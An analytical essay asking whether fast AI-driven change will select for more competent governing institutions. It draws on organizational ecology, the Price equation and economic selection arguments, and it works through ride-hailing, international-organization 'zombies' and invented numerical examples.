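# Will rapid AI-driven change select for more competent governing institutions?

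## The argument that fast change will replace weak institutions

A governing institution is an organization that makes, applies or enforces public rules. Examples include national governments, food-safety agencies, city taxi commissions and the World Health Organization. They differ widely in competence, meaning how well they achieve their public purpose, including under unfamiliar conditions. A drug regulator may handle routine applications reliably for decades and then struggle when a new disease requires decisions within weeks.

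Advanced AI, meaning AI that can do most cognitive work at least as well as people, would confront nearly every governing institution with unfamiliar conditions at about the same time. Some people who worry about this hope that fast technological change in the years before advanced AI will replace weak governments, agencies and international bodies with more competent ones.

In *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff*, written in the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, the AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna (2020) considered a scenario in which AI transforms the economy over several years before fully general AI appears. Institutions would then have time to learn from experience, act on warning signs and agree that they faced a serious problem. Krakovna pointed out that the pandemic had offered the same opportunities and that most institutions had missed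 them. Western governments had at least a month of warning while the virus spread in China, but most did not use it to stock up on protective equipment or build testing capacity. Krakovna suggested that, in the upheaval of a slow takeoff, institutions that could not keep pace would perhaps be "replaced by more competent ones", but added that the world might instead grow more chaotic, with old institutions failing and nobody forming better ones quickly enough.

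If better institutions will arrive unaided, there is less need to build or reform them now, and the people who would have done so can work on something else. If they won't, the years spent waiting are lost. Dean Ball, the main staff writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, argued for waiting in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, an organization that gives career advice. He asked why anyone should work hard to adapt ageing institutions to artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly what "advanced AI" means here) when AGI will change the practice of government itself. He would rather first see what institutional designs become possible. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, described the opposing worry. Rules and the systems that support them take time to put in place, so people who wait for clarity may act too late, while those who start early can correct their mistakes from year to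 year.

Farrell and Shalizi (2026) report a blunter version of the case for waiting in *AI as Social Technology*. Shortly after the 2024 US election, one of them asked a person close to DOGE, Elon Musk's project to cut the federal bureaucracy, whether firing large numbers of expert staff would harm national security. The person replied that it was a non-issue because AGI would come in 2026 and the government would have to eliminate most of the jobs then anyway. One conversation is thin evidence about what drove the cuts, and Farrell and Shalizi say that the cuts had many causes. But the person did treat a forecast about future institutions as a reason not to mind losing the present ones.

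### The five premises

Nobody appears to have defended the whole argument in print. Writers at Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, have remarked that few people have analysed how AI interacts with institutions. This section therefore reconstructs the argument, setting out the steps needed to conclude that fast change leads to better institutions, without assuming that anyone makes a special effort to improve them.

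1. AI-driven change puts weak governing institutions under strain.
2. Political authorities close or shrink the institutions under strain, or the public bypasses them.
3. This happens more to the less competent institutions than to the competent ones.
4. The organizations that take their place are more competent, and stay so.
5. Enough of this happens before advanced AI arrives.

The argument's conclusion is that, by the time advanced AI arrives, fast change will have replaced weak governing institutions with much more competent ones.

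The argument works only if all five premises are true. Someone who gives each premise a probability of 80%, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give all five together a probability of about 33% (0.8⁵). At 90% per premise, the probability is about 59%. So a person can find every premise fairly plausible and still not have good reason to rely on the conclusion.

Each premise could fail. AI might ease the load on weak agencies by drafting their documents and sorting their case files, allowing them to carry on much as before. Or the strain might be real but have no consequences for the agency. A tax office that takes longer to answer letters every year, for example, can still be the only tax office. Replacement could also come too late to help, for instance if it takes forty years and advanced AI arrives in ten.

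The argument depends on both which institutions fail and what replaces them. Suppose a country has 100 agencies, 50 of them competent, and a shock closes 20 of the weak agencies and 5 of the competent ones. The competent share rises to 45 out of 75, or 60%. The government then founds 25 new agencies to replace those that closed. If 15 of them are competent, the share stays at 60%. If only 5 are, it falls back to 50%, after considerable disruption. The argument also requires the gain to last, but a new agency with able founders may decline under the same hiring rules and budget process that weakened its predecessor.

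Now suppose that the shock closes 10 competent agencies and 10 weak ones. The country can still end up with more competent agencies than before if more than half of the 20 replacements are competent. But the whole improvement then comes from the quality of the new agencies. The shock made room for them without singling out weak agencies for closure, and the hopeful argument leaves out the work of designing better ones.

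Refuting a premise would show only that this argument gives no reason to expect institutions to improve. They might still improve in some other way.

### Ride-hailing and the taxi commissions

The argument seems most plausible where a new technology lets people stop relying on a public body that serves them badly. Samuel Hammond, chief economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, discusses one such case, taxi regulation, in *AI and Leviathan* (2023). He explains it using transaction costs, which are the costs of finding someone to deal with, agreeing terms and checking that the other side keeps to them. Someone hailing a cab on the street cannot tell whether the driver is safe or the fare is fair. Cities dealt with this by licensing and regulating taxis, but Hammond says the quality was poor.

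Once smartphones arrived, an app could connect rider and driver directly, ratings could partly replace licences, and software could set prices and plan routes. Hammond reports that taxis in New York City went from about 90% of trips to about 10% in five years. He describes the result as a small regime change, in which governance of the market passed from a public commission to competing private platforms. He adds that many of the remaining traditional taxis survive because of leftover privileges, such as special access to the airport.

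This is as good a case as I know for the hope that fast change will replace weak institutions. Riders strained the old system and bypassed it one trip at a time, without a city council having to vote to abolish it. This took five years, which is fast by the standards of public reform. AI should make search, bargaining and monitoring easier in many fields at once, so the same thing could conceivably happen to product-safety inspection, the settling of small disputes or professional licensing. In each case the worst public provider would presumably lose users soonest, because its users would have the most to gain by leaving. If AI also makes it cheap to set up a rival organization, the replacement could be operating well before the old body has finished declining.

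Hammond's example has several weaknesses, though. The apps arrived in both well-run and badly run cities, and he does not compare the two, so the example is evidence that the public can bypass a regulator but weak evidence on whether competence protects one. The shift in the share of trips measures what riders preferred, but a city also has to consider things like congestion and drivers' earnings, which riders have little reason to weigh. New York's Taxi and Limousine Commission also survived and licenses the platforms' drivers and vehicles, although the platforms took over part of its job. Finally, riders could switch, but a family living beside a nuclear plant cannot choose a different nuclear regulator.

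Hammond predicts that slower governments will break up or retreat to a few core tasks while private organizations supply much of the rest, and he does not offer the example as a promise of better government. In the opening part of the same series, he treats this displacement as one of two dangers facing liberal democracy, the other being an AI-powered surveillance state. He ends the later part by warning that the early stages of AI may upend the institutions people will need when more dangerous systems arrive, which is close to the opposite of the hopeful conclusion. He told the Center for Humane Technology that he expects institutional change on the scale of past technological transitions, but compressed into less time. That prediction also concerns the size and speed of change, and leaves open whether the resulting institutions would be better.

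He sounds more hopeful in a later essay for the Foundation for American Innovation, where he imagines an "Uber for governance" in which competing software platforms take over many government functions with the help of AI-enabled reputation and dispute-resolution systems. But he is describing a strategy that people would have to carry out. Government would first have to use information technology to streamline its own core services, which would make room for private alternatives.

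In *The Future and Its Friends*, Ball (2025) expects that some new institutions will outcompete existing ones, "sometimes viciously", while others will form layers on top of the old. His main example is the scientific laboratory, and he defines an institution as people together with their rules, habits and norms, so his claim is about institutions in general rather than government specifically. He also expects many people to fight for the status quo, and his greatest worry is that they will succeed. He calls the future he wants "hard-won", which suggests that he doesn't expect better institutions to win on their own.

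The premises about strain and displacement have advocates, but the claim that the replacements will be more competent has much less support, and Farrell and Shalizi give a reason to be wary of it. Public agencies constantly choose between goals that have no common measure. The Work Projects Administration, a Depression-era US agency, had to trade off stimulating the economy against helping the unemployed immediately. Farrell and Shalizi are responding to people who expect AI to take over the work of bureaucrats, but their point applies just as well to any successor organization. A faster agency would face the same choice, and people who rank the two goals differently could disagree about whether the new agency was an improvement.

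### Three routes to better institutions

Organizational ecology is a field of sociology that studies how organizations are founded, grow and die across whole populations, such as all the breweries, newspapers or labour unions in a country. Michael Hannan and John Freeman launched it in the late 1970s with models borrowed from biology. Its researchers compile records of foundings and closures, often over many decades, and estimate how the death rate varies with an organization's age, its size and the number of its rivals. Hannan and Freeman argued that much of the change in a population comes from new kinds of organization replacing old ones, because existing organizations have structural inertia, meaning that their core features tend to change more slowly than their surroundings. However, the field's models explain which organizations survive, and doing a public job well is only one of the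 things that might help an organization survive, so the theory supports the hope for more competent institutions less than it first seems to.

A country might end up with better institutions in three ways. The five premises describe one of them, selection, in which a population of organizations changes because some kinds die, shrink, grow or attract imitators more than others.

An organization adapts when it changes but continues to exist. Krakovna judged that governments had generally reacted faster to the Omicron variant than to the original coronavirus, and took some hope from this that institutions can improve with practice, at least on dangers similar to those they have already met. The record was uneven, as Britain and Canada brought in travel bans when Omicron was already spreading at home. The governments and health agencies were mostly the same ones throughout the pandemic. AI itself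 might help institutions adapt. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) suggests that very rapid technological progress could bring formidable new challenges but also tools for far more competent governance, which existing institutions could in principle adopt.

In deliberate founding, people create a new institution because they have judged the existing ones inadequate. The security expert Bruce Schneier calls for this in *Rethinking Democracy for the Age of AI* because he thinks political and economic systems designed in the eighteenth century are poorly suited to the twenty-first.

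In practice the routes mix, most of all in the public sector. An entrepreneur with an idea for a better taxi service can often start one and see whether customers come, but a new regulator usually needs a statute, a budget and a legislature willing to pass both. Selection among firms can therefore draw on a steady supply of newcomers, most of which fail, while selection among governing institutions can happen only after somebody deliberately founds alternatives.

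## What selection is, and how competence differs from the ability to survive

The third premise of the hopeful argument is that weak institutions close, shrink or lose their users more often than competent ones do. Testing it requires distinguishing how well an organization does its job from how likely it is to last. People who call an organization "successful" usually don't distinguish the two.

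Competence is how well an institution achieves its public purpose, in both familiar and unfamiliar conditions. Nobody can judge it without first settling what that purpose is, and an institution may serve one purpose well and another poorly.

Fitness is an organization's expected survival, growth and imitation by others, whatever the cause. A powerful patron, a constitutional guarantee or skill at winning budget fights adds to fitness, and good work may too. The definition uses expected survival because if fitness meant actual survival, "the fittest survive" would be true by definition. An agency with a 95% chance of lasting the decade is fitter than one with a 60% chance, even if the first happens to close and the second survives.

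### Closed successes and surviving failures

The World Health Organization's smallpox eradication programme was one of the clearest successes in public administration, and its competence led to its closure. It wound down after the World Health Assembly declared the disease eradicated in 1980. In *Operationalizing Institutional Vitality*, a policy brief on diagnosing the health of international organizations, Gray (2026) writes that decline may be the proper end of a body that has fulfilled its purpose. Other closures are harder to interpret. The US Congress stopped funding its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, although many scientists and legislators valued the office's reports. The closure is a familiar example of a good agency being shut down, but even this is disputed, because critics thought the reports were slow and duplicated other work.

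Agencies can also grow after they fail. US intelligence agencies did not prevent the attacks of September 11, 2001, and their budgets then rose steeply. The increase was defensible because the threat had turned out to be larger than earlier budgets allowed for. But when a legislature responds to failure by funding a remedy, it often makes the failing agency bigger.

Some organizations survive despite performing poorly. In *Permanently Failing Organizations*, Meyer and Zucker separate performance from persistence and dispute the old view among economists that efficient organizations constantly replace inefficient ones. A failing public shipyard, for example, could survive because its staff, its suppliers and the surrounding town need it to stay open much more than they need it to build good ships.

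Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, tried to count such cases among seventy international organizations that aim at free trade between their members, using records from 1948 to 2013. An organization counted as alive in a given year if it met at least once and its members traded at least as much as a standard model predicted from factors such as the size of their economies and the distance between them. If it was active but its members traded less than predicted, it was a "zombie". If the main yearbook of international organizations omitted it or listed it as inactive, it was dead. About 52% were classed as alive, 38% as zombies and 10% as dead, so roughly two in five of those still operating were not delivering the trade they existed to promote.

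This is a rough measure of competence. Members may trade little for reasons beyond the secretariat's control, and an organization may do useful work outside trade. The Economic Community of West African States, founded in 1975 to integrate the region's economies, never achieved much trade liberalization. In 1990 it turned to security and intervened in Liberia's civil war, and Gray reports that it now has what many regard as the most effective peacekeeping machinery in Africa. It failed at its founding purpose, yet it grew and became competent at one it took up later. Even a dormant organization can be useful. Gray points out in the 2026 brief that it keeps its legal authority and institutional memory at low cost, so member states can revive it when politics allows.

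Gray's study of zombies also gives some support to the hopeful argument. Gray used the hardship allowance that the US State Department pays in a secretariat's home city, which is zero in Brussels and 50% in Freetown, as a proxy for how easily the organization attracts good staff. Organizations in more attractive cities were more likely to be alive, and so were those whose staff had real power over policy. However, Gray's definition of "alive" includes performing well. When Gray compared dead organizations with all the others, those with more staff autonomy were still less likely to be dead, but the result for the home city was not statistically significant. This evidence links good staff more clearly to whether a surviving organization works or sits idle than to whether it survives.

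### What selection requires

*The Selfish Machine?*, a paper by Boudry and Friederich on whether AI systems will evolve as living things do, restates the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. Individuals must vary, the variants must survive and reproduce at different rates, and offspring must resemble their parents in the traits that cause those differences. Selection can therefore make governing institutions more competent only if agencies differ in competence, the competent ones last longer, grow more or attract more imitators, and the agencies that replace the others resemble the competent ones.

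Variation is easy to find among bodies that exist in many copies, such as city taxi commissions or state health departments. It is scarcer at the national level, because a country has one central bank and usually one nuclear regulator. These can be compared only with their counterparts in other countries, and no authority can close a worse one in one country and give its work to a better one in another.

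Some institutions survive longer than others, but it is doubtful whether this is linked to competence. *Not With A Bang, But A Whimper*, a study of organizational failure, starts from two stereotypes: a ruthless market weeds out failing firms, while a government organization holds a monopoly and does not maximize profit. The study does not claim that real organizations fit either stereotype, and what causes public organizations to close is an empirical question. Still, a monopoly removes the most obvious way bad work could close an organization, because dissatisfied users have nowhere else to go.

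Inheritance gets less attention than it should. Hodgson and Knudsen (2004) apply the idea of replication to firms, whose habits and routines can pass from one organization to another. An agency's routines include how it checks an application, whom it promotes and what it writes down. A new agency usually takes its staff, hiring rules and legal templates from the government that ran the old agency, and often from the old agency itself. Inheritance may therefore be strong without improving competence, because the new agency resembles its failed predecessor rather than a competent agency elsewhere. A reformer can quickly copy a competent agency's organization chart, but the judgement of its experienced inspectors is much harder to transfer.

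Organizations also fit the biological model loosely in other ways. Boudry and Friederich draw on the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's distinction between textbook and marginal cases of Darwinian evolution. They list empires and human societies among the marginal cases, which grow at different rates without clearly reproducing. They add that when variants borrow freely from one another, lines of descent mix and natural selection "loses traction" as an explanation. Such borrowing can still improve government, since an agency can learn from its neighbour without any institution having to close. But that improvement comes from adaptation, so it can't be counted in the hopeful argument as a benefit of weak institutions dying.

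Fast change makes copying the previous generation less useful. Nunn's *History as evolution* sets out a model in which each generation chooses between two actions, and the better one depends on the environment. A person can copy someone from the previous generation without any loss, or give up κ to find out which action is right. The right action yields β and the wrong one loses β. In each generation, a shock redraws the environment at random with probability Δ. Copying persists in the long run only if Δ is below κ/β. If κ is a fifth of β, copying dies out once the chance of a shock reaches 20% per generation. At 10%, about 56% of people copy. The model concerns individuals, so applying it to agencies is an analogy, but they seem to face the same difficulty, because the faster conditions change, the less a new agency gains from reproducing what worked for the last generation of good ones.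 Broad abilities, such as recruiting able people or noticing mistakes early, should stay useful longer than particular procedures.

### The Price equation

George Price, an American chemist who turned to population genetics, published an equation in 1970 that separates selection from other sources of change. Give each agency a competence score z, and let w be the number of agencies in the next period that descend from it: 0 if it closes, 1 if it survives, and more if others copy it. Then

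w̄ Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

Here z̄ is the average competence of the population, Δz̄ is the change in that average from one period to the next, and w̄ is the average of w. Cov(w, z) is the covariance of fitness and competence, which is the average across agencies of each agency's difference from average fitness multiplied by its difference from average competence. It is positive if more competent agencies tend to last longer or attract more copies, and negative if less competent ones do. The last term, E(w Δz), is the average difference in competence between agencies and their descendants, with each agency weighted by its w. For an agency that survives without being copied, Δz is the change in its own competence over the period.

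An agency founded from scratch has no parent in the old population, so Price's equation needs an addition to include it. Suppose that nobody copies, that w is simply each agency's chance of surviving, and that the government fills every gap. Survivors then make up a share w̄ of the new population and newcomers the remaining 1 − w̄, which gives

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz) + (1 − w̄)(z_new − z̄)

where z_new is the average competence of the newcomers. The terms on the right now correspond to selection, adaptation and deliberate founding, in that order.

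*From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) applies a version of the equation to organizations nested inside larger ones, splitting the covariance into a part between groups and a part within them. The two parts can have opposite signs. Well-run governments might outlast badly run ones while, inside each government, the less competent departments win the budget fights. Harré also stresses that covariances involve no assumption about causes. If rich cities have both better agencies and safer budgets, competence and survival will be correlated even if competence doesn't help agencies survive, and a shock to city budgets could then end the correlation.

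Suppose a government has 100 agencies, of which 50 score 4 for competence and 50 score 6, so the average is 5. Over five years, 90% of the weaker agencies and 94% of the better ones survive, leaving 45 that score 4 and 47 that score 6. The government founds 8 replacements that score 5 on average. The scores now total 180 + 282 + 40 = 502, so the average has risen from 5.00 to 5.02.

The equation gives the same answer. Each weak agency is 1 point below average in competence and 0.02 below average in survival, and each better agency is 1 point and 0.02 above, so multiplying the two differences gives 0.02 for every agency. The other two terms are zero because the survivors have not changed and the newcomers are average.

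| Case | Survival, agencies scoring 4 | Survival, agencies scoring 6 | Average score of replacements | New average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competence helps a little | 90% | 94% | 5 | 5.02 |
| Competence makes no difference | 92% | 92% | 5 | 5.00 |
| Competence hurts a little | 94% | 90% | 5 | 4.98 |
| Competence helps a lot | 70% | 94% | 5 | 5.12 |
| Helps a little, with better replacements | 90% | 94% | 6 | 5.10 |

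These figures are invented, and real survival gaps could be larger or smaller, but some points hold more generally. In the second case, eight agencies close and the average does not change, so turnover alone is no evidence of improvement. In the third, the same turnover slightly lowers the average. Even when weak agencies close at five times the rate of good ones, as in the fourth case, the average rises by about an eighth of a point. In the last case, four-fifths of the gain comes from founding better agencies and one-fifth from selection. Adaptation can easily match such gains. If each survivor in the first case improved by a tenth of a point, that alone would add 0.09 to the average, more than four times the contribution of selection.

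The example also shows why inheritance matters in the long run. Suppose that in every period half of the new agencies score 4 and half score 6, whatever the mix among the survivors. The average then rises towards 5.25 but never passes it, because as good agencies become more common they also make up more of the closures, and they are replaced by newcomers that average only 5. If new agencies instead reproduced the mix among the survivors, the average would keep rising slowly towards 6.

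### Do the survivors behave as if they had optimized?

Economists have argued for decades over how much can be inferred from survival, mostly that of firms. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, Alchian (1950) observed that a manager facing an uncertain future cannot simply choose the most profitable action, because each action has a range of possible outcomes. He proposed analysing the market instead of the manager, since firms that make a profit survive and those that make losses disappear, whatever anyone in them was thinking. In his illustration, thousands of travellers leave Chicago on roads chosen at random, and only one road has petrol stations. An observer who knows which road that is can predict where the traffic will be, even though no traveller had any foresight.

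Alchian argued that a firm needs only a positive profit to survive. It can earn one by being better than its actual competitors, just as someone wins a race "even if all the competitors loaf". He also gave luck a large role. In an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day, and each pair stops when its players are level again. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. If the players left the game to their heirs, about a dozen pairs would still be playing after a thousand years. Long survival is therefore weak evidence of merit, for a government agency as well as a firm, unless we know how many started out.

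Alchian thought that imitation played the role of heredity, as firms copied whatever the successful ones seemed to have in common. He was less sure about learning by trial and error, which requires comparing the results of different actions. When the environment is changing, a firm can't compare them reliably, so it learns little more than whether its last action was tolerable.

Milton Friedman went further in a 1953 essay on method. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization*, the introduction to a journal's special issue, treats his argument as the extreme form of economic selection. Friedman wrote that whether firms decide by habit, by chance or by anything else, those whose behaviour happens to match the informed pursuit of maximum returns will prosper and expand, while the rest will lose resources. He concluded that economists may analyse firms as if they maximized returns, much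 as one can predict an expert billiard player's shots by assuming that he knows the mathematics. Applied to government, the argument would be that surviving agencies behave as if somebody had designed them to serve the public well.

Sidney Winter examined this argument in his Yale dissertation, finished in 1964. Winter (2016), in *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research*, recalls building simple models of an industry under selection and finding that Friedman's conclusion depended on several unstated assumptions. Hodgson (1994), in *Optimisation and Evolution*, describes the project as an attempt to find when selection would in fact favour maximizers. The most basic requirement is that firms' behaviour persists. A firm that chooses the best policy by chance this year has no reason to repeat it next year, so its profits do not help any lasting behaviour to spread.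 Habits do persist, but a habit that is best under today's prices may be a poor one under tomorrow's. The best policy must also be among those that firms have tried, and firms that use it must turn their profits into growth. This last condition is uncertain. Although firms differ lastingly in performance, *Systematic Differences and Random Rates* notes that the evidence on growth does not show low-cost firms steadily outpacing the others.

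The philosopher Jon Elster objected that eliminating inefficient firms takes time. If market conditions change faster than those firms disappear, the firms alive at any moment are suited to past conditions. This objection weakens the hopeful argument more than it weakens Friedman's, because the hopeful argument depends on rapid change. Rapid change may well kill more organizations, but it also gives any one set of conditions less time to select among them.

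Later models show that survival may not track skill, even under strong selection. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* describes a model by Denrell, Liu and Le Mens in which performance depends partly on skill and partly on luck that carries over from one period to the next. If extreme luck is common enough, the best results come increasingly from lucky firms, and selection can work against the most skilled ones. In William Barnett's work on competition, large organizations enjoy protection that lets them survive even when they are weak. Small organizations have to be strong to survive, so the large survivors are weaker competitors than the small ones.

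Barnett's case is the closest to government, where many organizations are large and well protected. Even if Friedman were right about firms, his argument would apply to public agencies only if something played the role of profit. A firm's income comes mostly from customers who can judge what they bought, at least roughly, and can go elsewhere, while an agency's comes from a legislature or a finance ministry. The agency survives by satisfying these funders, and how far that rewards competence depends on what they can observe about its work and what they want from it.

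## Why surviving organizations tend to resist change

A public agency's funders may struggle to judge how well it does its job, but they can usually see whether it delivers the same service as last year and can account for its spending. Hannan and Freeman, who founded organizational ecology, built a general theory of survival on these two qualities and concluded that selection favours organizations whose core features are hard to change. If they are right, surviving one period of upheaval may be weak evidence that an institution can cope with the next.

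Hannan and Freeman (1977), in *The population ecology of organizations*, doubted the usual explanation that organizations differ mainly because managers adapt them to threats and opportunities. They accepted that managers do this, but argued that many obstacles limit how much managers can change. An organization has already spent money on equipment and specialist staff that it can't easily turn to other work. Its leaders know only part of what happens in their own departments. A reorganization takes resources from some departments, which object immediately, while the benefits are spread across the organization and arrive later. Shared norms also keep people from seriously considering some options. Few research universities, for example, would respond to falling enrolment by giving up teaching.

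Other obstacles to change come from outside the organization. Laws restrict which activities it may start or stop, and it loses people's support if it drops the work they expect of it. Information about the outside world also takes the most resources to gather when conditions are unstable, which is when leaders need it most.

For these reasons, Hannan and Freeman expected populations of organizations to change mainly through new organizations replacing old ones. They pointed out, for example, that failing churches do not become shops. They did not claim to have shown how strong inertia is, and they called for research on it. Until that research showed otherwise, they said, they would doubt that learning and adaptation explain the main features of the organizational world.

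### From reliable routines to inertia

In 1977, Hannan and Freeman treated inertia as a condition that makes selection important. In 1984, they argued that selection also produces inertia.

They argued that modern societies favour organizations that are reliable and accountable. A reliable organization produces results of similar quality each time, and an accountable one can document how it used its resources and reached its decisions. A passport office needs both qualities, because applicants expect the same rules to apply to everyone and auditors expect to trace each decision. The office can meet these expectations only if it keeps its structure stable from day to day, so that a new clerk examines an application much as the previous clerk did. It therefore trains staff in standard procedures, settles who has authority over what and writes the rules down. These routines also make the office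 harder to change, so selection for reliability and accountability also favours inertia.

The argument applies mainly to an organization's core features. *Theory and Research in Organizational Ecology* (Singh and Lumsden, 1990) lists these as stated goals, forms of authority, core technology and marketing strategy. Organizations may change peripheral features, such as the number of deputy directors, quite often.

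By this argument, selection can favor organizations that resist change even when their routines don't suit present conditions and the public needs new ones. Suppose a new disease arrives and a drug regulator's usual eighteen-month review is far too slow. If the regulator improvises, some of its decisions will be inconsistent and at least one may be badly wrong, and a legislature may then take away its powers. If it keeps to the usual review, patients will go without treatment, but the regulator can defend itself by showing that it followed the rules.

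In *The evolution of inertia*, Hannan, Pòlos and Carroll (2004) derived a formal version of this claim. In a population that no new organizations enter, the median level of inertia rises over time because organizations that avoid certain changes die less often. These are changes in one unit that force changes in the units connected to it, and while they spread, the organization diverts time and money from its work to reorganizing. The effect is stronger where units depend on one another in intricate ways and leaders can't foresee what a change will set off, as in most large governments. The theorem holds only where reorganizing raises the death rate, which has to be tested.

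### The risks of being new and of starting again

The theory also offers a reason why young organizations die at higher rates than old ones, a pattern ecologists call the liability of newness. The sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe argued in 1965 that people in a new organization have to learn unfamiliar roles, learn to work together, and win customers from established rivals. Hannan and Freeman added that a new organization lacks the routines that would make it reliable. As it develops them with age, its risk of death falls and its inertia rises.

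Most studies find that organizations' death rates fall with age, but this could happen even if no organization ever improved. Suppose that half of all new organizations have a 20% chance of closing each year, the other half have a 4% chance, and these chances never change. The average chance of closing is 12% in the first year. After ten years, most of the higher-risk organizations have closed, and the average among the survivors is about 6%. Singh and Lumsden report that Hannan allowed for such hidden differences and still found that death rates fell with age. Size also complicates the finding, because most new organizations are small, and small ones die more often at any age.

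The pattern also varies between populations. Some organizations start with money or goodwill that protects them for a while, so their risk of death peaks a few years after founding. A new public agency might follow the same course, since it usually begins with a statute, a first budget and politicians who have just publicly backed it.

The liability of newness is a problem for the hopeful argument because whatever replaces a failed institution will be young. If the upheaval continues, the replacement will face it while still at the age when organizations are most likely to fail.

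Hannan and Freeman thought that a major reorganization could put an old organization back in a newcomer's position, because it destroys the routines that made the organization reliable. Amburgey, Kelly and Barnett tested this idea in *Resetting The Clock* (1993), using the histories of 1,011 Finnish newspapers over 193 years. They estimated that a newspaper's risk of failure rose immediately after a change and then declined over time, much as it would if the newspaper were starting again. The size of the effect depended on the newspaper's age when it changed.

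This is good evidence that the risk of closing rises at first after a change, because the data cover almost two centuries and include the newspapers that closed. It is weaker evidence that the change causes the closures, because a newspaper that is losing readers is more likely both to try something new and to close, and it is hard to adjust fully for this with historical records.

The study's other main finding was that once a newspaper had made one kind of change, it became more likely to make the same kind again, although this effect also faded. Changing is partly a routine too, and organizations do it more readily when they have practised it recently. That may help an agency that has just learned to revise its rules quickly, but it may equally explain why some agencies reorganize every few years without improving.

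Research on whether organizations become more rigid with age has produced mixed results. Singh, Tucker and Meinhard found that as voluntary social service organizations aged, they changed core features, such as their sponsor, less often and peripheral features, such as their chief executive, more often. US airlines also made core changes less often as they aged. But semiconductor companies' strategies moved further from their starting points as the companies aged, and a study of daycare centres found no steady trend.

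### When change improves survival

Several studies found that change did not raise organizations' death rates, and in some it improved survival. In *Between a Rock and a Hard Place* (1992), Heather Haveman studied California savings and loan associations from 1977 to 1987, when deregulation and volatile interest rates disrupted their business. She found that moving into new markets could improve their finances and their chances of survival, especially when the new activity built on skills they already had.

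William Barnett and Glenn Carroll's distinction between the process and the content of change helps to reconcile this with the newspaper study. The process disrupts the organization, because staff must learn new routines and build new relationships while their usual work suffers. The content, meaning the form the organization ends up with, may leave it better or worse suited to its surroundings. A change improves survival if a better fit outweighs the disruption. The distinction is sensible, but it makes the theory harder to refute, since a defender can attribute any successful change to good content. Researchers need to measure the two effects separately, for instance by checking whether the added risk fades after the change, as it did among the newspapers.

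Which of the two effects is stronger depends on how long the new conditions last. In their 1984 paper, Hannan and Freeman defined an organization as inert if it reorganizes much more slowly than its surroundings change. A regulator that needs three years to rewrite its rules can keep up with technology that changes every twenty years, but not with technology that changes every year. Faster technological change can therefore make an institution inert even if it reorganizes as quickly as before.

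An example with invented numbers shows how this affects selection. The termination hazard is the chance that an organization open at the start of a year closes during it. Suppose conditions have just changed, and an organization that stays as it is has a hazard of 7%. Reorganizing would eventually lower the hazard to 3%, but the disruption adds 10 percentage points in the first year, with the addition halving each year after that.

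| Situation | Still alive if it reorganizes | Still alive if it stays as it is |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions change once; after 3 years | 76% | 80% |
| Conditions change once; after 10 years | 60% | 48% |
| Conditions change every 3 years; after 9 years | 43% | 52% |
| Same, but each missed adjustment adds 4 points to the hazard; after 9 years | 43% | 35% |

If conditions change once and then settle, an organization that reorganizes is better off after about five years. If they change every three years, an organization that reorganizes each time never benefits before the next change arrives. Organizations that never adjust then survive more often, even though they are always out of date. The last row shows the opposite result, under the assumption that missed adjustments accumulate until they threaten the organization's existence.

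The effect of faster change depends on how much being out of date raises an organization's risk of closure. In a competitive market, it may raise that risk a great deal. But a public agency with a guaranteed budget could repeatedly fail to adapt, doing increasing harm to the public, while its risk of closure hardly rises. In that case, faster change would favour the agencies that stay as they are.

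### Specialists and generalists

Institutions might avoid the problem by being built as generalists, which do many things tolerably, rather than specialists, which do one thing well. But Hannan and Freeman used a model from the biologist Richard Levins to show that uncertain conditions only sometimes favour generalists.

Let the environment switch at random between two states, with probabilities p and q = 1 − p. An organization has fitness W₁ in the first state and W₂ in the second. If each state is short compared with the organization's life, the organization experiences roughly the average, and its overall fitness is

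A = pW₁ + qW₂

Ecologists call such an environment fine-grained. If each state lasts a long time, one bad spell can kill the organization before conditions improve. For this coarse-grained case Levins used

A = W₁^p × W₂^q

which punishes a very low value in either state.

Suppose a specialist has fitness 0.9 in its good state and 0.3 in its bad one, a generalist has 0.55 in both, and the two states are equally likely. In the fine-grained environment, the specialist scores 0.60 and wins because it can survive bad spells that end quickly. In the coarse-grained environment, its score falls to 0.52 and the generalist wins. If one state occurs 90% of the time, the specialist in that state wins in both environments. If the states are equally likely but make similar enough demands that a generalist can reach 0.7 in both, the generalist wins in both environments.

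*Niche width and the dynamics of organizational populations* (Freeman and Hannan, 1983) tested these ideas on restaurants in 18 Californian cities. According to Singh and Lumsden, the results agreed with the model. They also thought that too few studies had compared its predictions with the simpler view that variety always favours generalists.

The model explains why preparedness is hard to sustain. A generalist has to keep capacity in reserve for conditions that are not present, and Hannan and Freeman pointed out that this capacity will look like waste in any comparison made at a single moment. In years without an epidemic, for example, a health department with an epidemic unit will seem less efficient than one without.

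The model's states recur with fixed probabilities, so it should not be read as a forecast for a period of rapid AI progress. A specialist in the model can wait for its good state to return, but for an agency built to review paper applications from humans, that state may never return. The generalist's advantage also depends on having met both states before, or at least on having abilities that suit both. In the model, preparing for a state that nobody has seen brings no advantage.

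### How numbers affect survival

An organization's chance of survival also depends on how many others like it exist. Ecologists call this density dependence, and *Long-Term Evolutionary Change in Organizational Populations* (Carroll, 1996) attributes it to two opposing forces.

When a kind of organization is new, few people take it for granted. Lenders are wary, suppliers and customers need persuading, and the law may stand in the way. Each additional organization makes the kind more familiar, but the first few add the most familiarity. Ten organizations form 45 possible pairs of rivals and twenty form 190, so competition grows faster than the population does. As a population starts to grow, increasing familiarity should therefore lower the death rate and raise the founding rate. Once the population is large, competition should reverse both trends.

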